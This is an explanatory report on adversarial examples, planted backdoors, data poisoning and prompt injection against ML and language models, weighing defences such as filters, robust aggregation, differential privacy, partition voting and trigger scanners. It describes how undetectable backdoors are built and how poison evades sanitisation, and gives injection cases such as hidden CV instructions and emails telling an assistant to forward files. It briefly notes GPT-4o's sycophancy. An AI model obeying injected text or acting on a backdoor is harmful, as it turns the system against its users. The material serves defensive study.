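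The proofs depend on assumptions about how widely the data are spread, and real photographs are far from random pixels. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks* adds that geometry can explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why they are so easy to find. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) therefore looks at the model's geometry instead of the data's. It attributes adversarial examples to the very high dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to one concept, and reports that this dimension is lower in robust models.

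These explanations are partly compatible, but they call for different repairs. If fragile patterns are to blame, a developer has to stop the model from using information that improves its accuracy. If the errors are accidents of one training run, better training might remove them without reducing accuracy. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found both kinds of error. They compared an attacked network with four others trained identically from different random starting points. When the attacker could make only very small changes, many of the altered pictures fooled the attacked network but hardly affected the other four, which suggests accidents of training. With larger changes, most altered pictures affected the other networks too, as expected if the networks share fragile patterns.

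In another test, the researchers selected alterations that did not carry over to the other networks, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the pictures. About 86% of the pictures returned to their correct label, whereas pictures from an ordinary attack kept the attacker's label 95% of the time. A training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly protected specifically against the accidental errors, so a defence against the other kind would still be needed.

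### How robust image classifiers have become

The main defence is adversarial training, which makes altered inputs part of the training problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y,\, \theta)\Big]$$

For each example, the inner step looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that does the most damage, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to withstand it. The operator is therefore anticipating the attacker, the reverse of poisoning, where the attacker has to anticipate the operator's training. The operator anticipates only attacks within the limits it has chosen for $\delta$.

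Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training to cut their network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. They measured this with the same quick attack they had used in training, and a more thorough one might have fooled the network more often. The network's average confidence in its mistakes was still 81.4%.

Later researchers adopted harder tests. RobustBench, a public comparison of defences, uses a combination of four attacks because a defence that stops one may fail against another. *VanillaBench* (2026) examines how much these defences reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, using 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench that were published between 2018 and 2024.

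Despite this effort, the problem remains unsolved even for tiny pictures. In the study by Crawford and colleagues, an adversarially trained network classified only 61.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when the attacker could change each value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The network was built for comparison, not to set a record, but its designers knew this limit in advance. At 32 steps, an eighth of the full range, the attacker could again exploit the fragile patterns. Changing the data instead of the training method helped far less. Ilyas and colleagues had proposed training normally on pictures reduced to their robust features, but when Crawford and colleagues repeated this, only 2.0% of answers stayed correct under the 8-step attack.

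The weakness also affects language models that accept pictures. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments in which slight changes to a picture made such models write text of the attacker's choosing, ignore safety restrictions or reveal a conversation. The picture component passes its error to the rest of the system, so training the language component to refuse harmful written requests may not help.

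### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Unlike the weaknesses that adversarial examples exploit, a backdoor is added deliberately, so the attacker can choose one that is unlikely to show up in tests. The 250-document backdoor, for instance, responded to a phrase that no normal test would include.

Suppose a backdoor's trigger occurs in one out of every million ordinary inputs. A test with 10,000 random inputs has a 1% chance of including it, and the tester would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance. Even if the test includes the trigger, the resulting mistake looks like any other, and a model that is 90% accurate makes about a thousand mistakes on 10,000 inputs.

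A more determined tester could search for triggers instead of waiting for one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that this search can be infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to secretly sell applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval.

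Their first method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a signature check to the model. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the numbers, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. For an applicant who pays, the company signs the message and writes the signature into those digits. A picture has enough room for this, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 lowest-value bits and a common type of signature needs 512.

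The theorem is that, if one-way functions exist, any training procedure has a backdoor of this kind that no efficient test from outside can detect. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though most of modern cryptography depends on them. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the secret key. Without that key, no efficient test can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. Seeing other people's triggers doesn't help anyone find a new one, just as reading signed letters doesn't help anyone forge one.

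This theorem applies to testing the model from outside. An auditor who inspects the model itself might recognise the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. The auditor still couldn't produce a working trigger.

Their second theorem covers auditors who can read all the weights, but it applies only to particular simple networks. One of these classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

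$$\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi\,(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

Training sets only the weights $w_i$. The numbers in $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and stay fixed. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $k$ and draws the $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot k$ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Since $\cos(2\pi(t+\tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi t)$, adding $k$ to any input reverses the sign of every term and therefore the model's decision.

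To anyone who doesn't know $k$, the $g_i$ look like ordinary random numbers. Detecting the difference would require an efficient solution to certain problems about lattices, which are high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers also rely on the difficulty of these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The trainer can use the customer's own data and follow the agreed algorithm exactly, since he tampers only with the random numbers. But anybody who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain $k$.

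None of these theorems covers the large networks behind today's chatbots, in which training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second method a proof of concept and leave open whether its backdoors would survive further training. They proved that backdoors from the first method can survive it, because anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A customer therefore can't count on a little extra training to remove a supplier's backdoor.

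### What users can and can't hide

The attacker in both theorems trains the model, so he has far more control than users do. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this difference matters. It considers attackers who can only supply training examples with labels that plant the backdoor. This setting covers most known poisoning attacks on language models.

Let $V$ be the attacker's secret rule for which inputs count as triggers. If training on $m$ labelled examples produces a model that follows $V$, a defender with $m$ labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn $V$ too. If $V$ is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn, the victim's training can't learn it either, so the model never acquires the backdoor.

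Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the key made the rule cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

The proof assumes the defender has full access to the model and already has correctly labelled examples of the trigger at work. An operator who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no such examples. Kaneko points out that reconstructing a rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor, finding one trigger or removing the behaviour. His result would help most after an incident, when investigators have collected cases and want to block future triggers as well as those already used.

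### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail, a defender can try to make any backdoor harmless without first checking whether the model has one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Instead of asking it for $x+y$ directly, the user picks a random number $u$ and relies on

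$$x + y = (x+u) + (y-u)$$

The program computes each bracket and then their sum. If each of the three steps has a 15% chance of error, the result is right at least 55% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is then almost certainly correct. The program never receives the original question, so an error planted for that question has no effect.

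The same approach can protect a learned model if the true answers have a suitable structure. For example, when they are close to a linear function of the input, the defender can calculate the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to random, ordinary-looking inputs, without seeing the weights. An attacker could corrupt those answers only by making the model wrong on a noticeable share of normal cases, which accuracy tests would show.

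Goldwasser and colleagues also proved guarantees for answers close to a polynomial, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The assumptions concern only the true answers, so a dishonest supplier can't violate them. But nobody has shown that the correct label of a photograph or the right reply to a question has such a structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. They also proved that no method of this kind can work for every possible set of data. A customer whose task is simple enough to qualify might have been able to train the model without outside help, although the method is meant to take fewer resources than training.

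A simpler treatment is to average the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input. The 2022 paper showed that this can neutralise triggers that depend on small changes. It fails if the attacker uses a larger change than the defender expected, or corrupts the answers for all the inputs around one target. Customers can also act earlier by supplying the random numbers themselves and requiring proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure. That would stop the attack on random numbers, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. It also doesn't suit a customer who hired the supplier for its expertise in designing the training.

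### Instructions and data in one stream

The third weakness is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. This makes prompt injection possible, and attackers can exploit it without careful calculation or a dishonest supplier.

Database injection looks like the same problem, and engineers have a reliable fix for it called the parameterised query. The website first sends the database a command with gaps for the visitor's text. The database interprets the command before it receives that text, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a value and never as a command.

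A language model has no equivalent of this second step. The operator's instructions and the outside text are both tokens from which the model calculates the next one. The operator can put markers around the outside text, but the markers are tokens too, and whether they work depends on what the model learned in training. The operator also can't prevent the outside text from influencing the answer, because a model that ignored a document couldn't summarise it.

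*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, says developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can database injection. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than an attacker and uses it on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can normally fix such a program, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk with a language model, and that some tasks are unsuitable for one because they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

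He accepts that several measures make attacks harder, including marking outside text and training models to give the operator priority. He has less confidence in lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. His view is a judgement about current designs, not a proof like the theorems on backdoors, and a future model might process instructions separately. But the history of database injection is a reason not to wait for such a model. That flaw has existed for nearly 30 years, and attacks peaked around 2010, after websites came to depend on databases but before most had adopted the repair.

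The best answer so far is to accept that the model can be confused and limit what it can do when it is. David C describes a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and others at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications to approach the problem through system design, and says that a second paper, by Beurer-Kellner and others, sets out designs for different situations. He also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has.

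Suppose an assistant can read a user's email, search her files and send messages for her. A stranger who emails her has no right to search her files or send messages for her, so under this rule, ordinary code turns off both abilities before the model opens the stranger's email. A hidden instruction to forward her files then always fails, however persuasive it is, because the code doesn't interpret the email.

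The rule can't stop the email from distorting the summary that the user reads. It also interferes with legitimate work. If the user asks the assistant to pay the invoices in her inbox, it has to take an amount and an account number from a stranger's email and act on them. The designer can require her to confirm each payment or allow payments only to known suppliers, but either measure makes the assistant less convenient, and a user who confirms dozens of payments a day may stop checking them.

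### Which failures belong to the model

The claim that a model is vulnerable despite secure software needs some qualification if ordinary code can prevent the damage. Two questions help separate the cases: would the attack have failed against a model that always did what its operator intended, and would it have failed against the same model with better controls around it? The answers differ across several attacks.

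| Attack | Would a better model have stopped it? | Would better controls have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting Tay to repeat abuse after a set phrase | No, if repeating was a built-in feature | Yes, by removing the feature |
| Replacing training pictures on expired domains | No, it would learn from the pictures it received | Yes, by checking each file's fingerprint |
| Planting a note in an assistant's memory through a summary button | Yes | Yes, by asking the user before saving |
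| Forwarding private files because an email said so | Yes | Yes, by restricting what the assistant can do |
| Raising a CV's score with hidden text | Yes | Partly, by removing invisible text |
| Altering a picture so that a classifier misreads it | Yes | Hardly, if the system has to accept pictures from strangers |

The first is a product-design fault and the second is a supply-chain fault. Calling them attacks on the model would assign them to researchers who can't fix them by training. A backdoor from a dishonest supplier is also a supply-chain fault, although it ends up in the weights and may be impossible to find there.

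The memory note and the forwarded files involve both a weakness in the model and a permission that the operator granted. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompt injection and related attacks result from a change in how companies use models, which now read outside data, operate tools and carry out actions. The same confusion in a chatbot without tools or private data would produce little more than a bad answer. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attack's impact can depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model.

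Only the last two cases fully support the claim. A recruiter can strip out invisible text, but a candidate can write a visible sentence that has the same effect on the score. No access rule can establish what the correct score is. The recruiter can still limit the damage by using the scores only to decide which CVs a person reads first, as long as somebody eventually reads them all.

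## Defences and what they cost

A recruiter can have somebody eventually read every CV, but a service with millions of users can't have people check every click, rating and web page it trains on, so it needs automatic defences. It can apply these before, during or after training. Li and colleagues point out that defences applied after training assume the defender has full access to the model and a small set of clean data. A developer usually has both, but a customer of a hosted service does not.

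### Identity checks, rate limits and source records

Sybil accounts are useful to an attacker only while they are cheap. Suppose a chatbot's developer trains on at most five ratings per account each month, and each account requires a phone number that costs an attacker 50 cents. The 200 poisoned ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* would take 40 accounts and $20. If Chatbot Arena had the same limits, 20,000 rigged votes in a month would take 4,000 accounts and $2,000. Such limits deter pranksters more than companies with a product to promote, and they work best against attacks that need many votes.

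Identity checks do little against real people who coordinate. The Chinese fan clubs had huge numbers of genuine followers, who could presumably have passed such a check. Strict checks also exclude some honest users, such as people without identity papers and employees who will only criticise their employer anonymously.

An operator can also record who supplied each example and when, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of the example, as Vassilev and colleagues recommend. A fingerprint reveals when someone has swapped a picture on an expired domain, but it can't show that the original wasn't poisoned. The records are most useful after an attack, when the operator wants to find everything else the attacker's account contributed. They also link people to what they wrote, possibly for years, which is a privacy risk.

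### Filters, and poison that passes them

Many filters discard training examples that look unusual, assuming that poison has to differ from honest data to have any effect. A restaurant site might discard ratings more than two stars from the mean, which would remove all 50 one-star ratings in the earlier example. But a group that knows the rule can give two stars instead. The mean then falls from 4 to 3.90, compared with 3.86 without the filter. The filter raises the number of people needed to do the same damage from 50 to 77, but it doesn't stop the attack.

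*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested this kind of attacker against five filters. Two measured an example's distance from the centre of its class, one in all directions and the other only along the line between the two classes' centres. Of the other three, one flagged examples that fitted a preliminary model badly, one flagged those that departed from the data's main patterns of variation, and one flagged those that lay far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data, and the operator discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class.

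Even though the operator threw out more examples than the attacker had added, poisoning raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on Enron email from 3% to 24%. The attack used about 124 poisoned messages in a set of 4,137. For a classifier of film reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. The same defences defeated older attacks that hadn't taken them into account.

One of the attackers' methods was to put poisoned examples close together. A single strange message has no near neighbours, but six identical copies each have five neighbours at distance zero, so they pass the fifth-neighbour test. Koh and colleagues proved that this clustering needn't weaken the attack. For two common types of linear classifier, copies of two distinct examples, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and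 that the accepted examples in each class form a region without dents or holes.

The other method was to work backwards from a faulty model. The attacker picks a *decoy*, a set of weights that fits its training data well but makes many errors on the test data. The attacker then calculates examples that will pass the filters and cancel the honest data's pull on the weights at the decoy. A collective uses the same balance to bring a model to the collective's target. On the Enron data, one version of this calculation took 27 seconds to reach an error rate of 17%. A more direct approach, which adjusted the poison step by step, took nearly five hours.

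These were linear classifiers, far simpler than current language models, and the attacker knew the training data, the test data and the training method. The attacker also chose word counts rather than sentences, so the messages might look odd to a person, and deduplication would remove exact copies. The attacks were less effective on two other datasets. Even so, the experiment refutes the assumption behind the filters, because examples that passed all five filters did serious damage.

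An operator can instead judge an example by its effect. In Nelson and colleagues' method, usually called RONI, the operator trains the model with and without the example, and rejects the example if including it lowers accuracy on a trusted test set. Checking a million examples this way takes roughly a million extra rounds of training, although later methods need less computation. RONI also misses any effect that the test set doesn't measure, such as a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear there. According to Vassilev and colleagues, filtering works better against attacks in which the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data than against stealthy ones.

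### Medians, trimmed means and AUROR

The operator can also leave the poison in the data but limit its influence. The median of the restaurant's ratings stayed at 4 however low the 50 critics rated it. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. Trimming 5% from each end of the 1,050 ratings removes all the one-star ratings and returns the mean to 4. With 100 critics, the same rule removes only 55 of their ratings, and the mean falls to 3.86.

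Rubinstein and colleagues used a similar idea against the junk traffic that had misled their network detector. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Rubinstein's team replaced the variance, which a few extreme hours can inflate, with the median distance of the measurements from their median. An attacker has to distort a much larger share of the hours to shift this median distance.

In federated learning, the server can apply such rules to the updates that participants send, for example by excluding those far from the rest. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get past these rules much as Koh and colleagues got past the filters, by adding a condition to their own calculations that keeps each malicious update within the accepted range.

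*AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) describes an early defence for this setting. When 10% of users mislabelled one digit as another, the shared model made the mistake they intended up to 99% of the time. When 30% of users were malicious, overall accuracy fell by 24 percentage points on handwritten digits and by about 9 on traffic signs.

For each number in the users' updates, AUROR sorts the submitted values into groups. If two groups lie far apart, it treats that number as a possible sign of poisoning. It then groups the users by their values for all such numbers and treats the smaller group as suspicious. In the tests, it identified all the malicious users when they made up 10% to 30% of the total. After it removed them, accuracy was at most 3 points lower than in training without an attack.

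These results don't extend to very small groups. Shen and colleagues note that AUROR needs an honest majority and a minimum share of attackers, which depends on the data. The résumé collective succeeded with less than 0.5% of the data, a far smaller share than any Shen and colleagues tested. The method also relies on honest users having similar data, so people with unusual handwriting could end up in the suspicious group.

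### Differential privacy and groups

Differential privacy expresses its limit on the effect of one record as an inequality. If $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, and $M$ is a training procedure with some randomness in it, then for any set $S$ of possible models

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. For an attack, $S$ could be all the models that repeat a certain false claim. If $k$ records change, the operator can apply the inequality $k$ times in a row, which gives

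$$\Pr[M(D_k)\in S] \;\leq\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_0)\in S] + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

Suppose honest training produces such a model 1% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is too small to matter. One poisoned record can raise the chance to at most 1.1%, and ten can raise it to at most 2.7%. With 47 records the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, five records are enough. The limit depends on the total number of poisoned records, so it is the same for one user who supplies 47 as for 47 users who supply one each. An operator who wants to protect against users therefore has to limit how many records each can supply.

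In practice, the defence can work against groups much larger than this. The usual training method shortens each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$ and adds random noise to the sum:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\beta}{B}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\text{clip}(g_i, C) + \text{noise}\Big)$$

where $\beta$ is the size of the training step, $B$ the number of examples in the batch and $g_i$ the gradient of example $i$. Planting a rare signal requires a few examples to pull the weights hard in the same direction. The clipping limits how hard each one can pull, and the noise, whose size is proportional to $C$, drowns out weak pulls.

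*Crowding Out The Noise* used résumés, two sets of pictures and records of bank customers to measure the effect on collectives. The researchers varied $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 15 and compared the results with ordinary training. On all four datasets, stronger privacy protection meant that a collective needed more members for near-perfect success. It also made the operator's own model less accurate, and the researchers concluded that a firm can't rely on it to block a collective without making its model uncompetitive.

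They also cite research in which differential privacy reduced accuracy for minority groups. One likely reason is that clipping and noise suppress rare patterns, whether those come from poisoned data or from a minority's genuine data. The researchers worry that platforms could use privacy as a pretext for weakening their users' campaigns, though they found no specific evidence of this.

### Guarantees from a majority vote

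*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a way to guarantee individual answers against poisoning. The operator divides the training data into $k$ parts, using a fixed rule that assigns each example based only on its own content. The operator then trains a separate classifier on each part and takes the most common answer. Adding or deleting one example changes only one part, so it can change only one vote.

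If the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the number of added or deleted examples that cannot change the result is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380. After 119 votes switch sides, the count is 501 to 499, and one more switch ties it. The answer is therefore safe against 120 poisoned examples if ties go to the original winner and against 119 if they don't. Altering an existing example counts as deleting one and adding another, which can affect two parts, so the guarantee covers only 60 or 59 alterations.

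This guarantee holds whatever the examples contain and however much the attacker knows, including how the defence works. It also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool the models if they were trained on clean data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column shows how many training images an attacker could add or delete with at least half of the test images still certain to be classified correctly.

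| Training images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Poisoned images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs (39,209) | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 1,000 | 44.5% | No figure, as accuracy is below 50% |

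The guarantee can't cover more poisoned images than half the number of models, but adding models leaves each with less training data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, each one learns from about 50 images and is right only 23% of the time. The best guarantee for that dataset covers nine images, or 0.018% of the training set.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn what pictures look like from the whole collection, using only the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models trained this way reached 89.0% accuracy, and their predictions for half the test pictures withstood 392 false labels. This defence might suit a museum that asks volunteers to label its photographs, but it doesn't suit a spam filter, because spammers write the messages.

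Aggregation defences add computation mainly when the system answers. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. A single model took 5.3 hours to train and 13.6 seconds to classify 50,000 test pictures. Sixteen narrower models took 2.9 hours to train but 77.9 seconds to classify the same pictures. Even if all 16 give the same answer, they can guarantee it against at most eight poisoned images.

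Both the lack of data and the computation needed for each answer become severe problems for a large language model. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of 500 votes, so at least 500 models. The largest model in the 250-document experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens, which would leave 520 million for each of 500 models. By the rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights instead of 13 billion. The developer would replace one capable model with 500 very weak ones and run all of them for every answer. It would also need a way to count votes between free-form texts, which rarely have the same wording.

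Better ways of dividing the data bring limited gains. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each model several smaller, overlapping parts, which strengthens the guarantees but multiplies the number of models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on robustness. Voting already comes within a constant factor of that limit when the models learn from data as efficiently as possible. If the conjecture is right, further progress will have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples.

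### Searching a finished model for backdoors

Testing a trained model on held-out data usually reveals general damage, but not a backdoor. At the lowest poison rates Hu and colleagues tested, the trained agent seldom issued the attacker's command even when the trigger was present, and never issued it on the same tasks without the trigger. To find such a backdoor, a developer has to search for the trigger or for signs of it inside the model.

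Scanners have improved recently. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one from Microsoft that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It detected 36 (88%) of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. The scanner doesn't inspect an agent's stored memories.

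Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20%, a scanner would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models. The rate matters because backdoors are presumably much rarer in practice than in tests. About half the models in one set of tests in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) had backdoors. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, only about one alarm in 12 is correct.

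*ToxScreen* (2026) planted backdoors in six language models and tried every token in a model's vocabulary as a possible trigger. This search could recover single-token triggers, but many tokens that nobody had planted also produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked 23rd for one model and 345th for another. A high success rate therefore shows that users can provoke the behaviour, but not that an attacker planted it. A developer may want to correct it in either case.

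Other detectors depend on the attack being strong or simple. *EntropyScan* (2026), which examines models that accept pictures, detected poisoned models more reliably as the poison rate rose from 0.14% to 5.71%. The poison rate from a small group of users would be at or below the bottom of that range. *BackFlush* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming narrow, explicit triggers and failing to generalise to misinformation. That gap is serious because many people who plant text for AI systems want to spread a false claim, not create a hidden trigger.

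A developer can also monitor the model while it works. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in controlled experiments with backdoors that researchers had planted, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal signals could recognise when the model was about to misbehave. The classifiers ranked a bad case above a harmless one more than 99% of the time, and some versions needed no examples of the trigger.

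A detection rate measured on standard attacks may not hold against an attacker who knows the scanner. Vassilev and colleagues report that Tramèr and others defeated 13 published defences against adversarial examples by designing a separate attack for each. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier who controls the training can plant backdoors that no efficient test from outside will find.

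### Rollback, retraining and unlearning

Since some poison will get through, an operator also needs to limit and undo the damage. In a staged release, a small share of users receive the new version first, so any fault harms fewer people. This helps only if someone is measuring the behaviour that has changed. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before it released the GPT-4o update that made the model more sycophantic.

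Restoring a saved version is quick, as OpenAI showed when it restored the earlier GPT-4o, but it works less well against gradual poisoning. In the network-monitoring example, restoring the version saved a day before the attack ended would lower the centre only from 160 megabytes to 155. To remove the whole shift, the company would have to go back twelve and a half days, which would also discard everything the software had learned from honest traffic in that time.

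A more precise remedy is to remove the poisoned examples and retrain. Vassilev and colleagues describe *poison forensics*, which traces an attack on the deployed model back to the training examples responsible. Retraining then completely removes the direct effect of those examples, if investigators have found them all. An office can retrain a small spam filter overnight, but pretraining a large language model again is extremely expensive.

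Unlearning tries to remove an example's effect without retraining. The approximation for adding one example also works in reverse:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{without } z} \;\approx\; \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

In the restaurant example, the mean is 3.857 with the 50 one-star ratings. The gradient for each is 2.857 and $n$ is 1,050, so removing all 50 adds about 0.136 and gives 3.993. The true mean without them is 4, so a little of their effect remains. With a large neural network, an operator can't easily check how much remains without doing the retraining they wanted to avoid.

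Partitioned training reduces the computation needed for exact removal. If the operator of a system of 1,000 separate models finds 20 poisoned examples, it has to retrain at most 20 models.

A developer who cannot identify the poisoned examples can try to remove the behaviour they caused. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which improved the removal of backdoors in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger, but is not guaranteed to work in general. Repairing the model also cannot undo effects outside it, such as the 200 genuine purchases that followed 50 fake ones in the bookshop's data.

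### Honest users who look like attackers

Defences slow a system down even when nobody is attacking it. If Gmail had held every spam report for a day to look for coordinated accounts, phishing campaigns that change hourly would have ended before the filter was updated to catch them. Filtering, noise and partitioning also reduce accuracy, and they reduce it more for some users than for others.

Suppose 960 customers give a restaurant four stars and 40 wheelchair users give it one star because they can't get through the door. The mean is 3.88, but the median is 4, and so is the mean after trimming 5% from each end. These two rules protected the restaurant from 50 conspirators, but they also remove the effect of a true complaint that matters to wheelchair users. No threshold fixes this, because the conspirators and the wheelchair users submit identical ratings.

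Filters that discard a fixed share of the data can do similar harm. If an attacker adds 30,000 poisoned messages to a million honest ones, a filter that discards 5% of the total removes 51,500. Even if it catches all the poison, it must discard 21,500 honest messages. Those could include every message in a language that accounts for 2% of the mail, if the filter scores that language as unusual. The model would learn nothing about that language, while its overall accuracy might hardly change.

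Honest dissent is especially likely to be discarded because it often arrives suddenly and from many people at once, for example when customers have just learned that a product is dangerous. An operator can reduce the harm by measuring accuracy separately for different groups and having people review clusters of data before the system discards them. Review takes time and money, and someone must judge which groups are legitimate. A platform may be tempted to make that judgement in its own favour.

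The table lists the main defences by the channels they cover. Defences that act on training data or weights do not protect against text that a system fetches as it answers. The operator can block sites where anyone can post, but the system then loses the first-hand advice on those sites.

| Defence | Channels covered | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and rate limits | Logged behaviour, ratings | None, but each false vote costs more | Excludes some anonymous users and people without papers |
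| Fingerprints and source records | Published text and pictures, ratings | Reveals later changes to a file, not whether the original was honest | Rejects harmless changes; stores who wrote what |
| Outlier removal | All training data | None against an attacker who knows the filter | Discards unusual honest data |
| Testing each example on trusted data | All training data, mainly for small models | None for effects the test set doesn't measure | Many extra rounds of training |
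| Median or trimmed mean | Ratings, updates in federated learning | Result stays within the range of honest values if attackers are under half (median) or fewer than the values trimmed at each end | Ignores honest minorities |
| Differential privacy | All training data | Limits the effect of one record, but weakens exponentially as a group grows | Lower accuracy, especially for minorities |
| Partitioned training with a vote | All training data, mainly for classifiers | An exact number of poisoned examples for each answer | Lower accuracy; many models to run |
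| Trigger search | Backdoors from any training data | None | False alarms; access to the model and computing time |
| Staged release and rollback | All training data | None; shortens the harm if someone notices it | Slower updates; loss of recent honest learning |
| Retraining without the poison | All training data | Removes the direct effect if investigators find every poisoned example | A full round of training |
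| Blocking open sites | Text fetched at answer time | Keeps out text from the blocked sites only | Loss of useful public advice |

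## How serious the risk is and why estimates differ

Whether these defences are worth their cost depends on how often people poison models and how much harm results. Nobody seems to know either. Vectra AI, a security vendor, reports in its guide *Data poisoning* that none of the analyst reports and surveys it checked gives an incidence figure. Vendors tend to quote alarming statistics when they can find them, which makes this admission somewhat more credible.

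Expert assessments differ widely. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research for policymakers, states that the practical feasibility of *tampering*, meaning interference with a system's development that changes how the system later behaves, "has not been established". Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of evidence about different attack channels as interchangeable.

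### Five kinds of evidence

A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, which may not hold for any real product. A laboratory attack shows that a method works on a system the researchers control. A test on a live product includes whatever filters the operator uses. An observed attempt shows that somebody thought the attack worth trying, but it may have failed. Confirming harm requires evidence that the attack changed the system's output and that somebody was worse off as a result.

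The table leaves out proofs because Kearns and Li's limit applies to any channel that supplies training examples. A dash means no well-documented public case is known.

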